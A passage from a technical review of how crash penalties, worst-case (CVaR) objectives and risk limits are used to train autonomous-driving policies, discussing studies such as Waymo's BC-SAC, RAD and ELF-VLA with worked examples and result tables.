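FPD-Drive's ablation gave a similar result. A teacher network proposed trajectories for each scene, and the PDMS simulator selected several high-scoring ones. Training on these raised the score from 94.1 to 94.7, and the safety correction then added another 0.2.

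Even those smaller shares aren't independent of the metric, because the simulator that computes it also labels the unsafe examples. A policy trained to avoid those examples may learn about danger in general, or about NAVSIM's particular thresholds and replayed traffic. Shang and colleagues list their reliance on the PDMS as a limitation.

Policies appear to learn what the score rewards. FPD-Drive's PDMS of 94.9 is slightly above the human drivers' 94.8, although it scores 99.2 on collision compliance and 99.5 on road compliance, while the humans score 100 on both. It makes up the difference by scoring higher on progress, with 91.3 against the humans' 87.5. In one published example, the human travelled 25 metres in four seconds, an average of 23 km/h, while FPD-Drive planned to travel 37 metres, an average of 33 km/h. The study presents this as an advantage. The faster plan may have been safe,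 but the score does not account for the human's reasons for driving more slowly.

Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first would choose the unsafe examples with one simulator and test the policy in another where traffic reacts to it. NegWAM's HUGSIM test comes closest to this, but NegWAM helped only in easy scenes. The second would repeat the repulsion training with safe neighbouring trajectories in place of unsafe ones. When neighbours surround the human's path, pushing the plan away from all of them has much the same effect as pulling it harder towards that path. If safe neighbours helped just as much, the gain would come mostly from closer imitation rather than from avoiding danger. None of the repulsion studies reports this comparison.

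The unsafe label is also crude because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a score of zero covers violations of very different severity. NegWAM therefore uses the same rule to push the plan away from putting a wheel over the kerb as from hitting a pedestrian. A developer could multiply each repulsion term by the estimated harm of the failure, which would bring the method closer to the expected-harm calculation, but neither NegWAM nor ReWorld does this.

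## Crash penalties in reinforcement learning

The penalties described so far apply to one planned trajectory that starts from a position a human driver reached. Many crashes result from several decisions in a row, such as accelerating towards a queue and then braking too late. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes all of those decisions itself in a simulator, so a crash penalty can change the earlier decisions too.

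### How the penalty reaches earlier decisions

Many of these algorithms rely on a critic, the second network that estimates the return still to come. Let $V(s_t)$ be its estimate in situation $s_t$. After every step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The advantage of a decision adds up these differences from that step onwards, with less weight on later ones:

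$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\kappa)^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a crash has a reward of −10 and ends the run. As the car approaches a queue, the critic's estimate is −2. The policy accelerates, and the estimate drops to −6. The policy then brakes too late and crashes. With a $\gamma$ of 1 and a $\kappa$ of 0.9, $\delta$ is −4 at both steps. The late braking has an advantage of −4, while the acceleration has an advantage of −4 + 0.9 × (−4) = −7.6. The acceleration therefore gets the larger correction, although the crash happens one step later.

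A collision term on a single plan can shift the waypoints that overlap a queue of vehicles, but it can't correct the earlier decision that put the car in that position. Recordings of human drivers also rarely start from such positions. The drawback of reinforcement learning is that it needs a simulator, and the policy has to crash many times before the critic's estimates become useful.

### Waymo's BC-SAC

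The 2022 study by Lu and colleagues is still one of the most informative tests of a crash penalty, because it compares imitation, reinforcement learning and a mixture of the two on the same large dataset. It is old for this field, and its policy received the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. The mixture, BC-SAC, combines behavioural cloning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Apart from that extra reward, the objective is the expected return plus the imitation term $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a\mid s)]$ described earlier. Training alternated between the two parts, with eight updates on the reward for every update on imitation.

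The reward is the sum of two graded penalties:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d-1,\;0)\qquad R_{\text{road}}=\text{clip}(-1-e,\;-2,\;0)$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $e$ is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip function keeps the second penalty between −2 and 0. Passing a parked car with a gap of 0.4 metres gives a penalty of −0.6 at each step, and touching the car gives −1. Driving 0.4 metres inside the road edge also gives −0.6, and being a metre or more beyond the edge gives −2.

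A collision at 60 km/h is therefore penalised no more per step than a light touch. The reward also has no term for progress, so a parked car with clear space around it gets the highest possible reward, zero. By the indifference test described earlier, no crash rate would be low enough to make driving worthwhile. Only the imitation term encourages the policy to move.

The discount factor was low, at 0.92. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the rate at which the recordings were sampled, a penalty one second away counts for 29% of its full value and a penalty two seconds away for 8%. An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes nearly two seconds, so the penalty carries little weight in the decisions that matter most at higher speeds.

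Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second scenes. To find the difficult ones, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 scenes that people had labelled. It predicts whether one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scene in simulation. They then ranked another 4 million scenes by this prediction and selected the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

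All the methods did best on difficult scenes after training on the hardest 10%. A failure in the table means at least one collision or departure from the road, and route progress is relative to the human driver's:

| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
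| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, BC-SAC failed 55% less often than plain imitation and 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. The 38% is the better estimate of the reward's effect, because closed-loop imitation also trains in the simulator but has no crash penalty.

Over all scenes, BC-SAC covered about 9 percentage points less of the route than closed-loop imitation, a difference much too large to be chance. It also failed more often, by 0.36 percentage points, but this may be chance, since the difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviations across each method's three training runs (0.26 and 0.35 points).

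Slower driving could explain part of the safety gain, but probably not all of it. When Lu and colleagues trained on all scenes instead, BC-SAC's route progress averaged 95.3%, and it still failed in only 3.72% of the hardest scenes, compared with 7.28% for closed-loop imitation. (Progress varied a lot between those runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points.)

BC-SAC also failed more often over all scenes than in the hardest 1%, which is odd. One possible reason is that replayed traffic can't brake, so a policy that falls behind where the human driver was can get in the way of a recorded car even in an easy scene.

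### Which failures the reward removed

Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures by type:

| Type of failure | Closed-loop imitation | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clips something at the side while moving | 16 | 8 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Leaves the road | 8 | 2 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 2 | 1 |
| Enters another lane or merges badly and collides | 0 | 7 |
| Departs from the recording, and another vehicle hits it | 6 | 15 |

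Both columns total 40, so the table compares the mix of failures, not how often the policies failed. Because BC-SAC failed less often in hard scenes, the counts understate the improvement in clipping and road-keeping and overstate the deterioration in the last two rows. Scaling the counts by the failure rates in the hardest 1% of scenes gives a fall in clipping from about 1.7% of scenes to 0.5%, and a rise in being hit by another vehicle from about 0.6% to 1.0%.

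The pattern matches the reward closely. Clipping and leaving the road are both failures of clearance, which the two penalties measure directly. The reward has no term for lanes or traffic rules, so a policy can get a higher reward by swerving into another lane to avoid a vehicle. Some of the 15 cases in the last row are probably artefacts of replayed traffic, since a real driver might have braked. Others may reflect hesitant driving that would also cause trouble on a real road.

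### Graded and yes-or-no penalties

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient from the simulator, so a developer could use a reward of −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Lu and colleagues tried this on a tenth of the hard training scenes, and it led to more failures than the graded reward. A yes-or-no penalty gives the same reward for passing a cyclist at 5 centimetres as at 2 metres, so the policy learns which is safer only from runs in which it hits the cyclist.

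Waymo also varied the weights. Failures were lowest when the collision and road-edge penalties had similar weights, and when neither imitation nor reward dominated. Adding a small reward for progress increased progress considerably with little loss of safety, while a large one made the policy worse. BC-SAC's main results don't include a progress reward, so adding a small one could probably have recovered some of the lost progress.

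More recent reward functions often combine graded and fixed penalties. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) uses a graded measure of the risk around the car alongside fixed penalties for collisions and leaving the road, on the grounds that the graded measure guides the policy before a collision happens.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, measured what such a graded term adds. In their reward, a crash at speed $v$ costs

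$$50\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right)$$

so a crash at the top speed of 6 m/s costs 50 and one at walking pace little more than 30. This gives the policy a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. Leaving the road always costs 50. Either event ends the run, and waiting too long ends it without a penalty, because a car at a junction sometimes has to wait.

The graded term measures risk on a scale from 0 to 1. For two vehicles in line, with a gap of $g$ metres and a desired gap of $r$, it is

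$$\left[\left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^{4}+1\right]^{-4}$$

With a desired gap of 2 metres, the risk is 1 at contact, 0.78 at 1 metre, 0.06 at 2 metres and almost zero at 4. One version of the term keeps the desired gap fixed, while another calculates it from a worst case in which the car ahead brakes hard and the policy's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before braking gently. If both cars are travelling at 4 m/s, the desired gap in this second version is 4.7 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty is based on time-to-collision instead. Only the riskiest road user counts at each step.

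Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies at junctions without traffic lights in CARLA and tested them at three other junctions:

| Traffic | Graded risk term | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | No | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 72% |
| Light | Yes | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% | 79% |
| Medium | No | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% | 60% |
| Medium | Yes | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% | 71% |
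| Dense | No | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 52% |
| Dense | Yes | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% | 63% |

The risk term reduced collisions by an average of 21 percentage points, or roughly 40%. Progress also rose, so these policies, unlike BC-SAC, didn't become safer by covering less ground. But they left the road more often, which in dense traffic cancelled out about half of the improvement in collisions.

Leaving the road was penalised at least as heavily as any crash, so a lower penalty doesn't explain why the policy did it. A more likely explanation is that the reward gave a graded signal about other vehicles but only a yes-or-no penalty for the road edge, apart from a weak term for staying near the middle of the lane. BC-SAC's reward was graded for both, and it left the road less often.

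All versions used the same speed-dependent crash penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether that penalty helped. Abouelazm and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs. Even the best policy crashed in a fifth of runs in light traffic, at speeds no higher than about 22 km/h, so these results are more useful for choosing a reward than for judging whether a policy is ready for the road.

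### RAD's reconstructed streets

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a camera-based policy in photorealistic copies of real streets. BC-SAC, by contrast, did not have to interpret images. The copies were built with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A computer can render the blobs from positions the recording car never occupied, so when the policy makes a mistake, it receives the images that would result.

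The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company Horizon Robotics, first trained the policy on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then chose and reconstructed 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic, using 3,968 for reinforcement learning and 337 for testing.

RAD uses yes-or-no penalties for four events: hitting a moving road user, hitting a static object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far away from that path's direction. Any of these events ends the run. The policy chooses speed and steering separately, and each penalty applies to only one of the two choices. The penalty for hitting a moving road user applies to speed, so the policy learns to brake for a pedestrian but not to steer around one.

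Because crashes provide a training signal only rarely, Gao and colleagues added directional hints. If the car hits something ahead, the hint makes every slower option more probable and every faster one less probable, instead of adjusting only the probability of the action the policy took. If the car hits an object on the left, the hint makes all the options further to the right more probable.

| Training after the initial imitation stage | Collision ratio |
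|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.143 |
| Both, with four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 0.089 |
| Both, without the penalty for hitting moving road users | 0.238 |
| Both, without the directional hints | 0.249 |

RAD's collision ratio was 61% lower than with imitation alone, falling from roughly 77 of the 337 test scenes to 30. The study's headline figure, a collision rate three times lower, compares RAD with earlier imitation policies, the best of which, VADv2, had a collision ratio of 0.270. Without the penalty for hitting moving road users, the policy was no safer than the one trained by imitation, even though it had practised in the same simulator. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that the crash penalty itself matters, not just the practice.

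Yes-or-no penalties may achieve little alone. In the last row, the policy trained with all four penalties but without the hints crashed slightly more often than the imitation policy. The hints address the same shortage of information as BC-SAC's graded distances, but they don't depend on how close the car came to an obstacle.

The best balance between imitation and reinforcement learning is less certain. Doubling the number of reinforcement steps per imitation step raised the collision ratio to 0.125, and halving it raised the ratio to 0.137. These are differences of 12 to 16 scenes between single training runs.

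Gao and colleagues don't report route progress. They measure deviation as the car's distance from the nearest point on the human's path, so a car that stops on that path has zero deviation. Some of the improvement could therefore come from driving more slowly. The replayed traffic limits this effect because it doesn't brake for a slow car, and the hint after a rear-end collision is to go faster.

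*RAD-2* (2026), a successor to RAD, combines reinforcement learning with a second network that scores trajectories. In the paper's own photorealistic test, it had a lower collision rate than the other systems compared, including RAD.

### When the human could see more than the policy

Crash penalties may also correct an error that even perfect imitation would not remove. Suppose the human drove in clear weather but the policy has to drive in fog, where it can see less. Copying the human's speed would be dangerous, and the recordings contain no examples of the slower, more careful driving that the policy needs. Researchers call this difference in information the imitation gap.

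*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a maze. An expert that always sees the goal walks straight to it. A policy that sees only nearby squares has to search for the goal first, but it never learns to do this by copying the expert, which never has to search. Reinforcement learning solves the maze because it rewards the policy for reaching the goal by any route.

They then restricted what a driving policy could see in Waymax, a simulator that replays Waymo's recordings. They compared plain imitation with imitation plus a penalty of −1 for every time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. The penalty part of the loss had a weight of 0.05, against 1 for imitation. The table shows the share of scenes with at least one such event, before and after adding the penalty:

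| What the policy sees | Scenes with a collision | Scenes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the recording | 22.24% → 21.17% | 7.78% → 6.69% |
| Its own position with errors of about 3 m | 22.26% → 20.94% | 8.73% → 7.25% |
| Other vehicles only 30% of the time | 23.00% → 21.70% | 7.96% → 6.85% |
| 6 m in every direction | 23.47% → 22.73% | 5.73% → 4.49% |
| 4 m in every direction | 24.30% → 24.25% | 7.18% → 4.28% |
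| 4 m within a 120° cone | 25.16% → 24.65% | 8.34% → 7.00% |

The penalty helped in every row, but collisions fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. They fell least for the policies with the most restricted view, which should have gained the most if the imitation gap were the main reason for the benefit. A car that sees only 4 metres ahead may have no time to react, whatever it has learned.

The policy with the full view improved too. Grislain and colleagues suggest that it also has an imitation gap, because human drivers have information it lacks, such as the sound of horns. But practising in a simulator would probably have improved this policy even without such a gap, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

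The way the penalty counts collisions may also have limited its effect. In the last row, the share of time steps spent in a collision fell from 5.73% to 3.70%, while the share of scenes with a collision hardly changed. A penalty for each time step of contact rewards the policy for ending a collision sooner, even if it doesn't avoid the collision. The study doesn't report route progress, but the policies trained with the penalty mostly stayed closer to the human's path, so they probably weren't just standing still.

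### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

Research in 2026 has applied these methods to vision-language-action models, which are much larger than BC-SAC's policy. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, fine-tuned one in CARLA. They kept its main networks fixed and trained a small additional policy to adjust the planned path and speed. The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\prod p_t-P$$

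where $\text{RC}_t$ is a reward for completing more of the route, the factors $p_t$ reduce it for minor faults, and $P$ is a penalty for a collision or running a red light or stop sign. A serious fault of this kind also ends the run, so the policy loses all the reward it could have earned on the rest of the route. The further it still had to go, the more a crash costs.

On 36 long routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, route completion rose from 21.2% to 47.2% after fine-tuning. The imitation policy completed none of the routes successfully, while CLEAR completed a quarter. Shi and colleagues don't report a collision rate for these routes, but the Driving Score, which falls with each infraction, was 87% of route completion before fine-tuning and 84% afterwards. Since the fine-tuned policy drove more than twice as far, this suggests it committed fewer infractions per kilometre.

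The improvement took 100 million simulated steps, with 64 simulators running for about six days. With 10 million steps and smaller batches, route completion was 17.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. A developer who tried a crash penalty with little compute could easily conclude that it makes the policy worse.

On Bench2Drive's short routes, the gain almost disappeared. CLEAR succeeded on 68.2% of routes and SimLingo, the imitation policy it builds on, succeeded on 67.3%, a difference of two routes. Both used the same language model. Success in giving way rose from 53.3% to 69.0%, but success in emergency braking fell from 88.3% to 83.4%. An average gain can therefore hide a loss in the situations for which developers want a crash penalty.

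Many other methods use reinforcement learning in a more limited way. The policy produces one plan from a recorded scene, a simulator scores it, and the run ends. A crash penalty in that score affects only that plan, not any earlier decision.

Open-loop and closed-loop post-training can produce very different results. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a model called AutoVLA in closed-loop scenarios that required it to get past a point of conflict safely. It succeeded in 59.5% of cases originally, 22.7% after open-loop post-training, and 78.5% after two rounds of closed-loop post-training. Progress in these scenarios followed the same pattern, at 0.827, 0.741 and 0.873 respectively. In paired scenarios that check normal driving, progress ended slightly lower than it began, at 0.915 compared with 0.948.

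### Why a larger penalty may change nothing

Many of these models learn by comparing several attempts at the same scene, so they don't need a critic. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, makes eight attempts per scene. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the eight attempts and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

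Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a larger crash penalty. Suppose seven attempts earn 0.9 and one crashes and earns 0. The crash has an advantage of −2.65, and each of the others has 0.38. If the developer changes the reward for a crash from 0 to −10, the average and the standard deviation change too, and the advantages stay the same.

The size of the penalty matters only when the safe attempts also differ from each other, for example in progress. A larger crash penalty then makes those other differences count for less. It doesn't make the crash count for more than about −2.65. Developers who choose a penalty from an acceptable crash rate, as the indifference test suggests, would lose most of that calculation in this step. (CARE-Drive, whose added safety penalties had no clear benefit, is the subject of a later section.)

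### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts crash and earn zero reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. This happens most often in the hardest scenes, where learning matters most.

More attempts may not help if they are all similar. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, the random changes to a plan amount to about 1.7 metres along the road and 0.26 metres sideways at each of three steps. The model's written reasoning also differs between attempts, which adds some variety. But if the only safe response is to move over by a whole lane, such small random changes are unlikely to produce it.

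Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, proposed a remedy called ELF-VLA:

1. The policy makes eight attempts, and the NAVSIM simulator scores each one.
2. For every attempt with a PDMS below 0.8, a larger model acts as a teacher. It sees the failed plan, its scores and the human's path, and writes a report on what went wrong and how to correct it.
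3. The policy reads the report and plans again.
4. If a new plan scores higher than all eight original attempts, training adds it to the group.

If the eight attempts score 0 and the corrected plan scores 0.9, the corrected plan gets an advantage of 2.83 and each failed attempt gets −0.35, which gives the policy a signal to learn from. Training treats the corrected plan as an answer to the original scene without the report, because the policy will have no teacher on the road.

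The table compares this with simpler alternatives on NAVSIM:

| Training | No at-fault collision | Road compliance | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.5 | 95.5 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.5 | 96.7 | 83.2 | 89.0 |
| With the human's path added to the group | 98.1 | 97.1 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| With a fixed message that the plan failed | 98.3 | 97.3 | 84.5 | 89.6 |
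| With the teacher's report (ELF-VLA) | 98.9 | 98.1 | 85.3 | 91.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning left the collision score unchanged, even though a collision with another vehicle sets the PDMS reward to zero. ELF-VLA raised the collision score by 0.4 points and also improved progress. Adding the human driver's path directly helped much less. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the policy assigns to that path, which makes it hard to learn from.

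The share of training scenes in which every attempt failed dropped from 2.73% to 1.08%. A failure here means any score below 0.8, which includes near misses and slow driving as well as crashes. The full reward also includes points for correct formatting and for ending near the human's endpoint, so rewards can differ even when every plan crashes. Training may then favour the crash that ends closest to the human's endpoint.

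Most of the gain seems to come from correcting poor plans, rather than from the hopeless scenes that motivated the method. When Luo and colleagues used the teacher only for plans that scored zero, the PDMS was 89.4, 0.4 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. Using the teacher to also correct poor plans that scored above zero added the other 1.6 points.

The choice of training scenes may matter as much as the teacher. Luo and colleagues trained the policy on 24,000 scenes in which it had failed or given inconsistent results, and it scored 91.0. It scored 88.9 with 24,000 random scenes and 89.1 with all 85,000. Luo and colleagues don't specify whether the teacher was active in all three runs. If it was, its reports added almost nothing without the selection, but if it was active only in the first, the comparison can't separate the teacher's effect from that of the selection.

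## Objectives for the worst outcomes and limits on risk

Even with a heavy crash penalty, ordinary training minimises the average loss over all scenes, most of them routine, and the developer has to choose the penalty in advance. Training can instead minimise the average loss over only the worst scenes. Alternatively, the developer can set a limit on expected harm, and training adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the limit.

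### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. Suppose a developer tests two policies on 1,000 scenes:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scenes | 990 with a cost of 1 | 995 with a cost of 1.5 |
| Failures | 10 with a cost of 100 | 5 with a cost of 100 |
| Average over all scenes | 1.990 | 1.9925 |
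| Average over the worst 5% | 20.8 | 11.35 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 100 | 50.75 |
| Average over the worst 0.5% | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary average loss is slightly lower for policy A, even though it fails twice as often. CVaR at 5% averages the loss over the worst 50 scenes instead. For policy A these are 10 failures and 40 routine scenes, so CVaR is (1,000 + 40)/50 = 20.8. For policy B they are 5 failures and 45 routine scenes, so CVaR is (500 + 67.5)/50 = 11.35, which makes B the better policy by this measure. If the fraction is 0.5% or smaller, CVaR can't distinguish the policies, because the worst five scenes are all failures for both.

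A higher crash penalty would also favour policy B. With the ordinary average, B is better only if the penalty for a failure exceeds 100.5, whereas with the worst 5% the threshold is 5.5. CVaR therefore makes the choice much less sensitive to the exact penalty. A severity scale is still needed because the worst scenes can include both deaths and scrapes.

For training, it helps to write CVaR as

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau(C)=\min_{z}\left\{z+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\;C-z)\right]\right\}$$

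where $C$ is the cost of a scene and the best $z$ is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction. For policy A, $z$ is 1. The 10 failures exceed it by 99 each, an average excess of 0.99 over all scenes, and 1 + 0.99/0.05 = 20.8. Only scenes that cost more than $z$ contribute to the policy's gradient, and with a $\tau$ of 5% each counts 20 times as much as in an ordinary average.

### Tail weights in adversarial self-play

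Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, applied CVaR to failures that they provoked on purpose. They started with Plan-R1, a policy that plans by choosing one short movement after another. A companion network predicts the movements of other road users in the same form. Training had two stages:

1. A copy of the prediction network learned to attack the policy. In each scene it picks one road user to drive so that the policy does badly, and sometimes a second to help. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the second attacker makes things worse for the policy.
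2. With the attackers fixed, the policy trained on each scene with normal traffic, with one attacker and with the pair.

Normal traffic has a separate loss, so CVaR applies only to the two kinds of attack. For each attack, Nie and colleagues calculate the regret, which is how much worse the current policy scores than a frozen copy of the starting policy does against the same attack. They assign the pair a probability of $p$ and the single attacker $1-p$. If $\mu$ is the probability of the attack with the larger regret, that attack's weight is

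$$w=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\mu}{\tau}\right)$$

and the other attack gets $1-w$. The study used a $\tau$ of 0.25.

Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and the pair causes the larger regret. An ordinary expectation would give the pair a weight of 0.1, so its gradient would have little influence. CVaR gives it a weight of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, four times as much, and would give it all the weight if $p$ were 0.25 or more. If the single attacker causes the larger regret when $p$ is 0.1, the pair gets no weight, because the single attacker's probability of 0.9 more than fills the worst quarter. For any $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75, the method trains only on whichever attack is worse.

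A $p$ of 0.1 means that the classifier predicts a second attacker is unlikely to add much. It doesn't mean that two drivers obstruct a car in one out of ten scenes on real roads. The method therefore protects against the worst part of an artificial distribution, and its relevance to real traffic depends on how realistic the attacks are.

Nie and colleagues tested several versions on nuPlan, using hard scenes with replayed traffic and randomly chosen scenes with reactive traffic:

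| Training | Hard scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (Plan-R1) | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Attacks weighted by their probabilities | 76.80 | 90.60 |
| Tail weighting removed | 77.40 | 90.55 |
| CVaR weights | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| CVaR weights, without the terms that preserve normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |

Without CVaR, training against the attackers didn't improve the score on hard scenes. The difference of about 3 points is large compared with the variation between training runs of the full method (a standard deviation of 0.40 over three runs). It is still surprising that the improvement should depend entirely on how training weights two attacks, since even the single attacker gives the policy a difficult situation to practise. It would be valuable for another team to repeat the experiment.

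When training concentrated on attacks without the terms that keep the policy close to its original behaviour in normal traffic, the score on random scenes fell below that of the starting policy (last row of the table).

A separate test on the hard scenes replaced the replayed traffic with traffic that the learned prediction network drove normally. The collision score rose from 89.2 for Plan-R1 to 93.4 for the trained policy, but progress fell from 87.9 to 83.6. On InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions, the overall score rose from 56.6 to 58.7. Training against attackers therefore closed only a small part of the gap between Plan-R1 and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which scored 69.6.

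### An earlier version on a racetrack

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a cautious driver against a reckless adversary in TORCS, a racing simulator. Both controlled the same car, with the adversary choosing one action after every ten of the driver's. The adversary joined only after 550,000 steps, because the driver never earned any reward when the adversary was there from the start.

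The driver earned a small reward for moving along the track and lost 2.5 when the car was stuck or damaged. Ten networks, which shared their early layers, estimated the value of each action. Pan and colleagues used the variance of the ten estimates as a measure of risk:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-0.1\,\text{Var}\left[Q^{k}(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose one action has an estimated value of 1.0 with a variance of 4, and another has a value of 0.8 with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance gives adjusted values of 0.6 and 0.75, so the driver chooses the second action. The adversary adds the variance instead, which leads it towards situations where the networks disagree.

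Unlike CVaR, a variance penalty applies to unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones, so an action that might turn out much better than expected is penalised like one that might end in a crash.

The table shows the average crash penalty per run, where zero is best:

| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no interference | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
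| Random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random interference and variance term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The variance term made almost no difference against a trained adversary unless the driver had also trained against one. With both the variance term and adversarial training, the crash penalty fell from 1.0 to 0.1. In testing, the driver chose actions by their average value and ignored the variance. So the variance terms could only have helped by changing the data the networks trained on, not by making the finished driver avoid uncertain actions.

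These figures are averages of each method's best results on an oval track where the main danger was the wall, so they are weak evidence about road traffic. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) develops the idea for a more realistic setting, using an ensemble of networks that predict a distribution of returns instead of a single value.

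### A limit with an adjustable penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning separates the reward for driving from the cost of causing danger. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $D(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $D_{\max}$ the limit, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le D_{\max}$$

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a multiplier:

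$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left[J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(D(\pi)-D_{\max}\bigr)\right]$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(D(\pi)-D_{\max})\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Take a limit of 0.6, a step size of 5 and a starting multiplier of 2:

| Update | Measured cost | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
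|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5 × (1.0 − 0.6) = +2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = +0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.5 | 4.0 |

The policy's cost starts well over the limit, so the multiplier doubles. As the policy becomes safer, the multiplier rises more slowly. Once the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, which lets the policy drive a little less cautiously. If all goes well, the multiplier settles at a value that keeps the cost at the limit.

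At that point the policy is solving the same problem as one with a fixed penalty of that size, but the developer doesn't have to find the penalty by trial and error. The multiplier also adapts to the rest of the reward, so if a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane weakened the penalty, the multiplier would rise to compensate. The developer still has to choose the limit, which raises the same questions about acceptable risk as choosing a penalty.

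Li, Yuan and colleagues used this approach for merging into traffic and derived the limit from the user's tolerance for risk. That may be appropriate for risks to the passenger, but other drivers haven't agreed to the risks they would face.

A policy can also have several limits, each with its own multiplier. This is closer to Koopman's proposal of separate minimum requirements than a single weighted total would be. Nie and colleagues set three limits, allowing collisions with road users in up to 5% of attacks, collisions with static objects in up to 3% and departures from the road in up to 2%. Their limits distinguish types of failure, but a developer could also set separate limits for harm to cyclists and harm to the car's occupants.

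### Li and Okhrin's limit on harm

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) limits a cost that combines collision probability and injury severity. Its policy chooses a target speed and sideways position, and a conventional controller drives the car to match them.

For each nearby road user, the method first checks whether the car's outline and the road user's would overlap at any moment on their predicted paths. If they would, it calculates a collision probability from the distance between the two, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. The probability is 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two. If the outlines don't overlap, the probability is zero, even for a plan that passes a cyclist's predicted position with 10 centimetres to spare.

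The harm to person A in a collision with B is

$$H_A=\frac{1}{1+\exp(4.457-0.177\,\Delta v_A-c)},\qquad \Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m$ is mass, $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed in metres per second, and $c$ is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear one. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, from the side at a relative speed of 50 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 13.1 m/s and the car's by 0.8 m/s, so the harm is 0.13 for the cyclist and 0.017 for the people in the car. The cyclist's larger figure comes entirely from being lighter. The published coefficients make no allowance for the fact that a cyclist has no seat belt or bodywork.

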